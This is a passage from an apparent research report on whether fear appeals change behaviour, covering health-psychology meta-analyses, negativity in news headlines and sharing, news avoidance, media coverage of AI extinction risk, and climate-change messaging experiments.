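The experiment did not show that fear backfires, though it is often remembered as proof that it does. Pupils who heard the strong lecture did slightly better than the control group, but with 50 pupils in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 18 points worse to 34 points better. The gap between the minimal and strong lectures is better supported, but its interval, from less than 1 point to about 55, only just excludes zero. These results depend on teenagers reporting their own brushing accurately.

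### Contrary results

Other psychologists soon found the opposite. *Psychic defenses against high fear appeals*, a paper about the controversy that followed, cites a study by Howard Leventhal and his colleagues in which a very frightening message persuaded more Yale seniors to get free tetanus shots than a moderately frightening one did. Chester Insko and his colleagues also found that high fear worked better than low fear.

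A related experiment by Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones, published in 1965, helps to explain the confusion. Students who read a more frightening booklet about tetanus were keener on vaccination but no more likely to get a shot. They were more likely to get one if they also received a campus map with the health centre marked and a request to plan when they would go. About 28% of the students who received both a frightening booklet and this plan got the shot, compared with 3% of those who received a frightening booklet alone. Nobody in the group that received only the plan got the shot. The students seem to have needed both a reason to act and a specific plan for doing so.

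By the 1980s the results were contradictory. Boster and Mongeau (1984), in *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages*, described some experiments in which more fear produced more compliance and others in which it produced less. One proposed explanation was that fear increases compliance up to a moderate level and reduces it beyond that. This was hard to refute because one team might call a message moderate when another would call it mild or extreme. A fair test needs at least three levels of fear in the same experiment, but most researchers used two.

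### Protection motivation theory

In 1975 the psychologist Ronald Rogers shifted attention from how frightened people were to what they believed about the threat and the remedy. His protection motivation theory began with three beliefs: how bad the harm would be, how probable it is, and whether the recommended response would prevent it. He proposed that people multiply them:

protection motivation = severity × probability × response efficacy

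If any of the three is zero, so is the motivation, much as in Fuld and Nevin's later account of inaction over nuclear war.

Rogers and Ronald Mewborn tested the theory in 1976 with messages about smoking, driving and venereal disease. The beliefs did not combine by simple multiplication, although a more severe or probable threat did persuade people more when the remedy was effective. In 1983 Rogers revised the theory. He added self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry out the response, and took account of what people gain by carrying on as before and what they pay to change:

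threat appraisal = severity + vulnerability − rewards of carrying on as before

coping appraisal = response efficacy + self-efficacy − costs of responding

Vulnerability here means a person's own chance of suffering the harm. For a smoker, the rewards include the pleasure of smoking, and the costs include withdrawal. Rogers now summed the beliefs within each appraisal but still expected the two appraisals to interact. A greater threat would strengthen people's intentions if they thought they could cope and might weaken them if they didn't.

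Adding the two kinds of efficacy gives a middling coping score to someone who is fully able to sign a petition but believes petitions are useless. The original multiplication handles this case better, since people have no reason to do something they believe is useless, even if they are able to do it.

### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

The communication researcher Kim Witte thought Rogers's theory gave fear itself too small a role. In 1992 she combined it with Leventhal's idea that people cope with a danger and with their feelings about it through separate processes. Her extended parallel process model divides the response to a frightening message into two appraisals.

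Readers first judge the threat. If it seems trivial or unlikely to affect them, they stop paying attention and the message has no effect. If it seems serious, they become afraid, which leads them to consider whether anything they could do would work. Those who think something would work engage in danger control. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* gives seeking information and forming an intention to get vaccinated as examples. Those who think nothing would work engage in fear control. They avoid the subject, reject the message or minimise the threat, which makes them feel better but does not reduce the danger.

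People can therefore be inactive for different reasons. Some never thought the threat was serious, while others did but saw no way to avoid it and stopped thinking about it. Both groups may tell a pollster that they are not worried, but a more alarming article might prompt the first to act and make the second avoid the subject even more.

Witte and her colleagues later devised a score to predict which process a person will follow. Suppose a newspaper publishes an article about an engineered pandemic that could end humanity, and a researcher asks its readers to rate the threat and their efficacy from 1 to 5. Threat ratings average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and efficacy ratings average 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1.0. To make the two comparable, the researcher subtracts the average from each rating and divides the result by the standard deviation. A reader's score is their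 standardised efficacy rating minus their standardised threat rating.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Threat rating | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Standardised threat | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Efficacy rating | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Standardised efficacy | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Efficacy minus threat | +0.5 | −2.0 |
| Predicted response | Danger control: she looks up who is working on the problem | Fear control: he skips the next article about it |

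Anna and Ben are equally alarmed and differ only in whether they think anything can be done. But if Anna read a second article that raised her threat rating to 5 and included nothing about remedies, her score would fall to about +0.1, close to the point where Witte expected people to switch to controlling their fear.

Researchers can use the score to compare readers with one another, but not to count how many have despaired. Both ratings are standardised within the group, so the average score is always zero, and roughly half of any ordinary group will score below zero whether the article was hopeful or hopeless. The score can also mislead about people who are not afraid. A reader who rates the threat at 2.7 and efficacy at 2.0 scores +0.5, the same as Anna, but will probably do nothing because they did not see the threat as serious.

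Witte's model supports critics of doom-focused coverage only indirectly. According to the model, people who are already fatalistic will respond badly to a frightening story, but critics also claim that such stories cause fatalism. Most experiments on fear appeals cannot settle whether they do, because the researchers did not report how their messages affected people's sense of efficacy.

### What the meta-analyses found

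A meta-analysis combines the effect sizes from many studies, usually giving larger studies more weight. Witte and Mike Allen published an influential one in 2000, covering nearly 100 studies. The strength of a fear appeal had correlations of 0.11 to 0.15 with attitudes, intentions and behaviour, equivalent to a d of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. They concluded that frightening messages changed behaviour most when they also conveyed high efficacy, and provoked the most defensiveness when they conveyed low efficacy. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, point out that Witte and Allen based this conclusion on an ordinary analysis of variance rather than a method designed for meta-analysis. Witte and Allen also treated a message as high in efficacy if it contained either kind of efficacy information, so their result cannot separate the effects of the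 two.

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, set a much stricter standard, accepting only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did as well as what they said. Six studies qualified. A greater threat changed behaviour when efficacy was high (d = 0.31) but had no significant effect when efficacy was low. Raising efficacy likewise changed behaviour only when the threat was high (d = 0.71). Critics of alarming messages tend to cite the first finding. The second suggests that reassuring people about a remedy does little unless they also believe there is something to fear.

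*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest of these meta-analyses, appeared two years later and combined 127 articles with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. It compared the most frightening message in each study with the mildest alternative, which could be no message at all, and averaged the study's measures of attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Frightening messages moved people in the recommended direction, with an average effect of d = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). The spread of results showed no sign that researchers had left unfavourable studies unpublished.

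In the 71 samples where researchers measured fear, the messages raised it by one standard deviation, while attitudes, intentions and behaviour moved by 0.30 standard deviations.

Efficacy also made a difference here. Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded whether each message contained a statement that the recommended action would work or that people could do it.

| | Samples | d | 95% confidence interval |
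|---|---|---|---|
| With an efficacy statement | 92 | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Without one | 154 | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |

Frightening messages worked about twice as well with an efficacy statement, but they still worked without one. This counts against the view that fear must backfire unless the message also offers a solution. However, the comparison is between studies, so messages with efficacy statements may have differed in other ways too.

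Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested the idea that moderate fear works best, using only experiments with at least three levels of fear. In 21 samples, the most frightening messages did about as well as the moderate ones (d = −0.05). They suggested that beyond a certain level, more fear makes no difference. The confidence interval (−0.34 to 0.24) is consistent with that, but extra fear could also make messages somewhat less or more effective.

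### The search for a backfire effect

Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for backfire effects by dividing the samples by message, recommended behaviour and audience. They found no category in which frightening messages did significantly worse than the alternative, and concluded that there were "no identified circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire.

In about 70 of the 248 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues listed, people who saw the more frightening message ended up further from its recommendation. Some of these results must be due to chance, since many samples were small. But Tannenbaum and colleagues estimated that about 85% of the variation between samples was real. If the true effects follow a bell curve around 0.29, that implies roughly a quarter of them are below zero. So fear appeals probably do backfire in some situations, but nobody has found a reliable way to tell which.

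Individual experiments have produced conflicting results on frightening messages that are low in efficacy. Jennifer Smalec and Renee Klingle urged people with bulimia to seek help. The more frightening message made them less likely to do so when it was low in efficacy (d = −0.60) and much more likely when it was high (d = 1.40), as Witte would have expected, but each comparison involved only 22 people. In Godwin Chu's 1966 experiment in Taiwan, which had 713 participants, fear helped even when efficacy was low (d = 0.36), although it helped far more when efficacy was high (d = 1.71).

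Some evidence suggests that the audience's anxiety matters too. When Janis and Feshbach re-examined their dental experiment in 1954, the strong lecture did little worse than the minimal one among less anxious pupils (d = −0.14) but considerably worse among anxious ones (d = −0.68). Sandman and Valenti predicted the same for people already terrified of nuclear war. But the dental experiment had only 51 pupils in its anxious group, so its result justifies little more than further research.

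### The dispute of 2018

In *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018) rejected the favourable reading of this literature, arguing that fear appeals change behaviour only in "specific, rare circumstances" because people with low efficacy respond defensively. They said a proper test must compare threatening with non-threatening messages at different levels of efficacy and measure behaviour, which very few studies do. Averaging results for behaviour with those for attitudes and intentions could make fear appeals look more useful than they are.

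Much of the argument concerned smokers and the pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets. John Malouff summarised Kok and colleagues' case in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour* (2018). They held that no convincing experiment showed fear appeals working on people with low self-efficacy, and that smokers have low self-efficacy for quitting. Malouff disagreed about how much confidence smokers have in their ability to quit and about what counts as evidence of causation. He also thought they had neglected prevention. A warning may keep a teenager from starting to smoke even if it does nothing for someone who has repeatedly failed to quit.

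Other critics pointed to a behavioural trial in which Noel Brewer and his colleagues had randomly assigned some 2,000 American smokers to receive either pictorial or text-only warnings on their cigarette packets. Over four weeks, 40% of the smokers with pictorial warnings tried to quit, compared with 34% of the others. This is good evidence that frightening pictures can change what people do outside a laboratory, though the pictures may work through disgust as well as fear.

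The two sides disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Both accepted that frightening messages have small effects at best on people with low efficacy, unless something else raises their efficacy. They disagreed about whether the messages then achieve little or do harm, and about how far to trust studies that measure only intentions. Both sides included researchers who had worked on the competing meta-analyses. Peters, Ruiter and Kok helped write the 2018 critique, and Dolores Albarracín, who co-wrote a reply to it, had worked on the 2015 meta-analysis and later published another.

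### Later evidence on response efficacy

That later meta-analysis, by Bigsby and Albarracín, covered 158 comparisons and 19,736 people. It left out attitudes and still found an average effect of 0.31 on intentions and behaviour. Bigsby and Albarracín also separated the two kinds of efficacy. Fear appeals had a larger effect when people were told the recommended action would work (d = 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages with no efficacy information). Telling people they were capable of the action had no detectable additional effect.

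But they could not test self-efficacy properly, because only one of the 84 manuscripts they used described an experiment that varied it independently of response efficacy. In that experiment, Sandra Wurtele and James Maddux encouraged women to exercise. According to the figures Tannenbaum and colleagues list, the threat had its largest effect on women who received no efficacy message (d = 1.42) and no effect on those told only that they were capable of exercising (d = −0.11). No theory predicts this pattern, and with 40 women in each comparison, it may be mostly noise.

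Bigsby and Albarracín also looked separately at frightening messages that cast doubt on the remedy, for example by warning that a condom might not prevent infection. These messages are the closest in this literature to a story saying that nothing can be done. In 17 comparisons with 1,311 people, they still moved people slightly towards the recommended action (d = 0.23). Messages that called the action difficult had a smaller effect, which could well be zero (d = 0.09, from 10 comparisons). Bigsby and Albarracín are cautious about these figures, partly because the frightening messages may have been better written than the ones they were compared with. Researchers also seldom run such experiments, since many consider it unethical to persuade people that they cannot protect themselves.

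The evidence is still weakest on behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review, found 54 articles, 42 of them published between 2020 and 2024. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions and made people more likely to look for information or recommend vaccination to others. Only one study recorded whether people got vaccinated. In that study, Sato and Takasaki used a flipchart about tetanus and found no difference between the versions with and without a fear appeal.

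### From health to politics

These results are difficult to apply to news about human extinction, partly because success is hard to define. In a fear appeal, someone describes a threat in order to recommend a response, and researchers measure whether people adopt it. A doom-focused article often recommends nothing, so researchers have no standard for scoring readers who go on to support a ban, stockpile food or cancel their subscription. Even the 154 samples without an efficacy statement mostly concerned familiar actions, such as wearing a seat belt, that people could believe in without being told.

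The link between the action and the benefit is also different. A tetanus shot protects the person who gets it whatever anyone else does, while someone who writes to a legislator about a treaty relies on other people at every stage. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that their government will sign, a 40% chance that rival governments will then comply, and a 60% chance that a treaty they all obey would prevent the catastrophe. The chance that all three happen is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 12%, before considering whether one letter makes any difference. Telling them that writing a letter is easy would not address this doubt. They lack collective efficacy, which neither Rogers nor Witte included as a separate part of their models.

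Alarming messages may be better at raising support for a policy than at changing personal behaviour. Quitting smoking takes weeks of effort, whereas a survey respondent can endorse a treaty in a few seconds without feeling able to do anything about the problem. Fear might therefore raise support for a law among the same people it discourages from campaigning for one. The health experiments do little to test this, because they rarely measure what participants think the government should do, whereas experiments on climate and AI messages often do.

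The few results from outside health show smaller effects than the overall averages. Bigsby and Albarracín found that frightening messages about the environment had almost no effect on intentions and behaviour (d = 0.06, from 11 comparisons), compared with 0.55 for cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues, whose review also included attitudes, found an effect of 0.24 for environmental and social topics. The difference between the two reviews could mean that alarm changes people's opinions about shared problems more readily than their actions, but it may have another cause, because they used different sets of studies.

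The experiments also differ from news coverage in their audience and timing. More than half of the samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected consisted of university students, and in about 80% of the samples with a recorded delay, researchers measured the outcome on the day of the message. Same-day measurement is a reasonable way to test whether a lecture persuades somebody to book a vaccination, but it can't show whether support would last through a campaign for an arms treaty, which can take ten years.

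## Why news outlets favour alarming stories, 1972 to 2026

Participants in fear-appeal experiments read what the researchers give them, but outside the laboratory, editors decide which dangers to cover and readers decide which stories to open. Outlets have commercial reasons to publish bad news, though weaker ones than the newsroom saying "if it bleeds, it leads" suggests, and the evidence on whether fear in particular attracts readers is mixed.

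### The issue-attention cycle

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that Americans take up and drop public problems much faster than the problems themselves change. He put this down partly to the nature of the problems and partly to the way the media interact with the public. Most major domestic issues, he thought, go through an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. A bad situation exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
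2. Dramatic events alarm the public, and people feel confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. People gradually realise that a solution would cost a lot and require sacrifices, often from those who benefit from the way things are.
4. Interest declines. Some people become discouraged, some feel threatened by the subject and suppress thoughts of it, and others get bored. By then a newer issue is usually entering the second stage.
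5. The issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals, but agencies and programmes created at its height usually survive.

In the fourth stage of Downs's cycle, some people feel something like fatalism, some feel something like Lifton's numbing, and others are simply bored. But Downs attributes these reactions to learning what a solution would cost, so a public that had read only hopeful stories might lose interest too. In his second stage, people are alarmed but also confident that the problem can be solved, and doom-focused coverage does little to encourage that confidence.

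Downs expected the cycle to affect problems that most people do not suffer from directly, that arise from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and that are not exciting in themselves. Existential risks meet the first condition because nobody has yet suffered the catastrophe. The risks from fossil fuels and AI also meet the second. Whether a risk is exciting depends on events, and nuclear weapons became less so once testing moved underground.

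Downs relied on his own impressions of public opinion. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in their paper *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for the cycle in US federal government records. They coded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, which came during or just after the height of public concern. They reported that activity was on average 66% higher after a peak than before it, which suggests that a short burst of alarm can have lasting effects.

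That average needs some caution because the "1930s" in their data cover less than seven years and the "1970s" more than twelve, which inflates the later totals. Five areas in their table peaked in the 1940s or 1960s. Annual activity was higher after the peak than before it in defence, international affairs and welfare, but lower in housing and transport.

### Agenda-setting

In 1963 the political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested this during the 1968 presidential campaign by asking 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most. The voters' ranking closely matched the amount of coverage each issue received, with a correlation of 0.97. McCombs and Shaw called this influence "agenda-setting". It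 affects how important people consider an issue, and can do so without changing anyone's opinion of a policy.

That left open whether news coverage shaped voters' priorities or reflected them. Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder tested this in 1982 by editing television newscasts. People who watched several days of news with added stories about weaknesses in America's defences came to consider defence a more important problem.

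Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White used the method outside the laboratory. They persuaded 48 mostly small American outlets to publish articles on agreed subjects in weeks that the researchers chose at random. In 2017 they reported that this produced 13,166 extra Twitter posts in the relevant policy area over the week, or about 63% of a normal day's posts. Posting is an easy form of action, but these people had come across the articles in the ordinary way or had joined a conversation that the articles started.

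Harold Zucker argued in 1978 that the news influences people more on issues they cannot observe for themselves. People notice rising prices without reading a newspaper, but they cannot judge the urgency of human extinction from personal experience. If Zucker was right, coverage should have an unusually large effect on the salience of existential risk.

### Bodily reactions to bad news

Psychologists have long described a negativity bias, the tendency to pay more attention to bad news than to good, and to react to it more strongly. Stuart Soroka, Patrick Fournier and Lilach Nir tested in 2019 whether people outside the United States share it. They showed about 1,100 people in 17 countries seven BBC World News stories in random order, according to the University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content*. Sensors on the viewers' fingers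 recorded their pulse and skin conductance, which rises when people sweat.

On average, viewers reacted more strongly to the negative stories on both measures. The difference was not statistically significant in every country, but with an average of about 65 participants in each, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Reactions also varied a great deal between individuals, and Soroka and his colleagues concluded that there is a large audience for positive news as well. Because participants did not choose the stories, the study shows how they reacted physically but not which stories they would have opened.

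### Upworthy's headline tests

Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012, commonly required editors to propose 25 headlines for a story. It then showed the most promising ones to randomly chosen visitors and recorded the clicks. By 2014 it was reaching about 50 million people a month. *When curiosity gaps backfire* gives an early example, in which Upworthy's founders changed a video's caption from "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" to "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This ...". The renamed video attracted 17 million views. The new caption gives people a reason to be curious but contains nothing frightening.

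Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, used these records to measure the effect of negative words in headlines. They analysed 12,448 tests from 2013 to 2015, covering 53,699 headlines, 205 million views and 2.8 million clicks. They used a standard dictionary to classify words as negative (such as "wrong" and "awful") or positive (such as "love" and "beautiful"). All the headlines in a test led to the same story, and each visitor saw one at random. The comparison therefore separates the effect of the headline from that of the event, which few studies of real news audiences can do.

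Their main model can be written in simplified form as:

log-odds of a click = baseline for that test + 0.015 × negative words − 0.008 × positive words + adjustments

Robertson and colleagues measure negative and positive words as shares of the headline, in standard deviations, and adjust for the headline's length and complexity and for how long Upworthy had been running. One standard deviation more of negative language raises the odds of a click by 1.5% (e^0.015 ≈ 1.015). In a headline of average length, about 15 words, they calculate that each negative word raises the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowers it by 1.0%.

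These are relative changes to a small number. On average, 1.39% of views led to a click:

| Headline | Clicks per 10,000 views |
|---|---|
| Average | 139 |
| With one more negative word | 142 |
| With one more positive word | 138 |

An editor who added a negative word would therefore gain about one click for every 3,100 people shown the headline. For a large site this is still worth doing, since the word is easy to add and three extra clicks per 10,000 views would have come to about 65,000 over the whole dataset. But other features of a headline can matter much more. In one test, two headlines for the same material both contained a word the dictionary counts as negative, but the one ending "It Still Crushed Me" had a click rate of 1.10%, while the one calling the material "Incredibly Troubling" had a rate of 0.66%.

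Robertson and colleagues also looked at words associated with particular emotions. They had predicted that fear and anger would attract clicks.

| Type of word | Prediction | Change in the odds of a click, per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness | More clicks | +0.7% |
| Joy | Fewer clicks | −0.9% |
| Fear | More clicks | −0.7% |
| Anger | More clicks | No clear effect |

Fearful language slightly reduced clicks, by about one click per 10,000 views. This contradicts the claim that fear sells, at least for the wording of headlines. Every test compared headlines for the same story, so the result doesn't show that people avoid frightening *subjects*. Counting fearful words also misses headlines that announce the end of the world in calm language.

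There are other reasons not to apply the results directly to news about extinction. Upworthy marketed itself as a source of positive stories, so its visitors may not resemble newspaper readers, although that makes their preference for negative words more striking. Click rates also fell as the site aged, and Robertson and colleagues think its style may have worked best while it was new. Facebook also changed its algorithm to show fewer headlines in that style.

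### Sharing bad news

Many people now see only the news that others pass on. In *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024), Watson, van der Linden and colleagues studied 95,282 articles from the *Daily Mail*, the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and the *New York Post*. Facebook and Twitter users posted links to negative articles 91% more often than to other articles. The difference was larger on Facebook (98%) than on Twitter (34%). On Facebook, it was larger for the two right-leaning papers (122%) than for the two left-leaning ones (70%).

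This figure is not directly comparable with the Upworthy effect, which looks far smaller, because Robertson and colleagues estimated the effect of one word in a headline, while Watson and colleagues compared whole articles. Watson and colleagues also could not assign articles at random. News of an earthquake that kills thousands is both negative and important, and people may share it because it is important. The difference remained after controlling for topic, but stories on the same topic can still vary in importance.

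Earlier studies of sharing had produced mixed results. Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman, for example, found that positive *New York Times* articles were more likely to reach the paper's most-emailed list. Because sharing is public, people may choose articles partly for how they will look to others. This could explain why earlier researchers often linked fear and anger to sharing, while Upworthy's readers, who clicked in private, showed no such preference. In a later experiment on climate messages in 63 countries, a gloomy message increased information sharing more than any other.

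Watson and colleagues suggest that journalists who see their negative articles spread will write more of them. They did not test this, but outlets now have more reason to care about how widely their stories are shared than in Upworthy's day. Jim Egan, lead author of the Reuters Institute's annual *Digital News Report*, said on the institute's *Our podcast* (2026) that in 30 of the 48 markets the report covers, more people get news from social media and video networks than from news websites and apps.

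### News avoidance

A steady supply of bad news may also drive readers away. In the 2026 survey, 42% of people said they sometimes or often avoid the news, almost the same as the year before but up from 29% in 2017. Over the past five years, the share of people interested in news has fallen by about 15 points, to less than half.

The 2025 edition asked people why they avoid the news. The main reasons, according to Singh (2026) in *Why 40% of people are avoiding news worldwide?*, were its effect on their mood (39%), the amount of news (31%), too much coverage of war and conflict (30%), and too much politics (29%). In Germany, where 71% of adults online avoided the news at least sometimes, 48% cited their mood, Bock (2025) reported in *Survey* for the news agency dpa.

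None of these answers amounts to fatalism. The closest was in the institute's 2022 report, where 16% of news avoiders said the news left them feeling powerless. People may misjudge their own motives, and the surveys include no questions about coverage of extinction.

Experiments confirm that bad news affects mood, but the change in mood may not affect people's decisions. In one experiment reported in *Negative news exposure does not affect risk or ambiguity aversion*, a negative news video raised viewers' average score for negative feelings from 13.4 to 18.9 (d = 0.88), a large effect for media research, while a neutral video made no difference. Yet the viewers of the negative video became no less willing to take risks.

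If alarming coverage does drive people away, an individual outlet has little reason to stop. An outlet that supplies one-fiftieth of the news a reader sees gets all the extra clicks from its gloomy headlines, but if the reader gives up on news altogether, other outlets bear almost all of the loss. Some outlets may not lose much. Egan noted that people who follow the news closely now make up only 20% to 25% of the audience but are as loyal and enthusiastic as ever. A newspaper that relies on their subscriptions could keep publishing alarming stories while the wider public turns away, and those stories would then mostly reach people who were already paying attention.

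### Solutions journalism

Some journalists have responded with solutions journalism, which reports how people are dealing with a problem, with evidence of how well the response works. It differs from cheerful news, which seems to have little effect. In *Staying informed without a cost*, young adults who saw positive news were no happier than those who saw neutral news, remembered no more of what they saw a day later, and reacted no less strongly to a stressful task.

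Reporting on solutions has somewhat better results. In a 2014 experiment in the United States, Alexander Curry and Keith Hammonds found that readers of articles that included a solution said they felt better informed and were more eager to share what they had read. The experiment relied on readers' own reports, and Hammonds worked for the Solutions Journalism Network, which promotes the approach.

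In a stricter test published in 2019, Karen McIntyre found that readers felt less bad when a story about a social problem included an effective solution, and they thought better of both the article and the solution. But they were no more likely to act on the problem or to intend to. In another paper that year, Denise Baden, McIntyre and Fabian Homberg found that catastrophic stories weakened people's intentions to help and that stories with solutions strengthened them. The two papers conflict on intentions but agree that solutions improve readers' mood. If low mood drives people away from the news, outlets have a reason to include solutions, though neither paper shows that doing so leads readers to campaign.

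Existential risks are hard to cover in this kind of journalism because no one can point to an extinction that a policy prevented. A reporter writing about homelessness, by contrast, can visit a city that reduced it and check the numbers. The nearest equivalents for existential risks are partial successes, such as the INF Treaty.

### How much AI coverage concerns extinction

Critics say doom has dominated coverage of AI. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* begins with *Time*'s June 2023 cover, which read "The End of Humanity", and gives examples of how popular such stories were. A *Financial Times* essay calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the newspaper's site the day it appeared. The *Guardian*'s Steve Rose said his article on worst-case scenarios for AI drew five times as many readers as its companion piece on best-case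 scenarios.

These anecdotes are about successful articles, and nobody collects similar ones about alarming articles that few people read. Rose's comparison is the most useful because both articles came from the same writer and newspaper. It is also compatible with the Upworthy results, since readers may be drawn to a frightening subject without being drawn to words that express fear. The headline on his worst-case article quoted a warning that everyone on Earth could "fall over dead in the same second", which contains no obvious word for fear.

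Studies of coverage as a whole give a less dramatic picture. A study of British headlines from early 2023, cited in the Freethink article, found that many were sensational and only 13% concerned helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI. The other 87% could include neutral headlines and headlines about ordinary harms, such as students cheating, as well as any about extinction. Lu Xian and colleagues examined 24,827 articles about generative AI published worldwide between 2018 and November 2023 and found their tone mostly neutral to positive. The main topics were business, companies' new technology, regulation and security, and education.

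The evidence from 2023 supports only the claim that British headlines in one period were mostly not positive, which is weaker than the claim that doom dominated. Neither study shows how much of the coverage in 2025 or 2026 concerned extinction, and the share may well have risen during the surge of September 2026.

Even an accurate count of articles could understate how much people read about extinction. Suppose that 5% of articles about AI concern extinction and that each attracts five times as many readers as an article on another aspect of AI. Extinction would then account for 21% of all reading about AI:

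(5 × 5) ÷ (5 × 5 + 95 × 1) = 25 ÷ 120 ≈ 21%

Others have complained that the press paid too little attention. On 30 May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. CNN objected that news organisations had treated it as just another headline and some major outlets had left it off their home pages. The two complaints are compatible, because a few extinction stories can be very prominent while most articles about AI cover other subjects. An editor who believes the warning will also think almost any amount of coverage is too little.

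The statement also made doom-focused coverage more likely, because its 22 words named no specific measures. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the organisation behind it, the Center for AI Safety, said that a long list of interventions would have diluted the message, according to CJR's *Q&A* (2023). Leaving out remedies was a sensible way to get people who disagreed about them to sign. But it left reporters with only a danger to describe, whereas the atomic scientists' campaign of 1946 and the nuclear freeze had also given them a proposal to explain.

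### Warnings as advertising

Companies that build AI have often given these warnings themselves, and some critics regard the warnings as marketing. After the 2023 statement, the linguist Emily Bender accused AI developers of shouting "Look a monster!" to distract people from harms such as data theft and biased systems. Other critics said that executives exaggerate the threat to look both powerful and responsible.

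Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that even a sincere warning about AI can work as advertising, whether or not the speaker intends it to. AI companies need enormous investment, and a technology powerful enough to end civilisation would seem able to handle office emails. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic and insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt".

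Showing that the speakers are sincere would not refute Serazio's argument, but he needs evidence that talk of extinction makes investors or customers spend more, and he offers none. If anything, his own study of more than 70 television advertisements for AI weakens his argument. He found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, which suggests that companies sell AI to ordinary customers by promising to make their lives easier. Investors may react differently because they are betting on how powerful the technology will become.

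The history does not fit well with the stronger claim that the industry created the extinction story to sell its products. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that AI companies have imposed the story on everyone else, yet he also mentions people who gave the same warning with nothing to sell. Bostrom published a book on the subject in 2014. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Ball accepts that the industry's leaders now seem to believe what they say. He makes a better point about journalists, who he says have asked too few questions about where the claims come from and have assumed that people who build a technology must be right about its future.

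The Freethink article instead blames the warnings on the rationalist and effective altruist movements, whose wealthy donors have funded hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. Some of those organisations want to stop AI companies from building more powerful systems. Their campaigns are therefore hard to explain as advertising for the companies, although a company might still benefit from them.

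Warnings are also risky for the companies, because they could prompt governments to intervene. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress to regulate the technology in the same month that he signed the 2023 statement. A cynic could reply that large companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin smaller rivals, so asking for regulation doesn't prove good faith either. John Mecklin, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, told CJR that the warnings would be useful if they led governments to take the dangers seriously and start working out how to manage them.

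## Climate change: fear, hope and support for policy, 2006 to 2026

Unlike most experiments on fear and health, those on climate change often measure policy support, and many use messages that read like news stories. The argument over climate fear took shape around 2006, when Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* reached a mass audience and Ereaut and Segnit criticised the British press for alarmism. Researchers have since warned communicators against using fear, then against using hope, and later found that the same gloomy message could improve one outcome and perhaps worsen another.

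### The case against fear

In 2009 the British researchers Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole published "Fear Won't Do It", an article based on interviews and focus groups about depictions of climate change. *Code red for humanity or time for broad collective action?* (2022), a Canadian study that reviews this literature, reports that O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole linked frightening and shocking depictions to a sense that climate change was distant in time and place. The two researchers accepted that such images attract attention but thought they seldom get people personally involved.

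Interviews can uncover reactions that a questionnaire would miss. But people are often wrong about what would move them to act, and interviews cannot show that frightening images caused anyone to do less.

Many people believe that the world is just and that people generally get what they deserve. A warning that global warming will ruin the lives of innocent children conflicts with this belief. *Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg and Willer, 2011) reported experiments and suggested that some people resolve the conflict by doubting the warning.

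The first experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* involved 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley. The students rated statements about how just the world is, then read a news-style article that either warned of devastating consequences or presented possible solutions. Those who believed strongly in a just world became more sceptical about global warming after the dire article and less sceptical after the hopeful one.

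Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes the second experiment, in which 45 people unscrambled sentences. Half were given sentences saying that justice prevails, and the other half were given sentences saying that it often does not. Everyone then watched a frightening video about global warming. Those who had read that justice prevails were more sceptical afterwards and less willing to reduce their carbon footprint.

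Random assignment makes these findings causal, but the groups were tiny. With about 22 people in each group, the second experiment was likely to detect an effect only if it was about d = 0.85 or larger, roughly three times the average for a fear appeal. The experiment suggests that a person's view of justice affects how they react to a frightening message, but it had no hopeful video for comparison, so it can't show that a hopeful message would have done better.

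Disbelief also differs from fatalism, since a student who thinks scientists are exaggerating might support strong measures if they found the evidence more convincing.

### The case against easy hope

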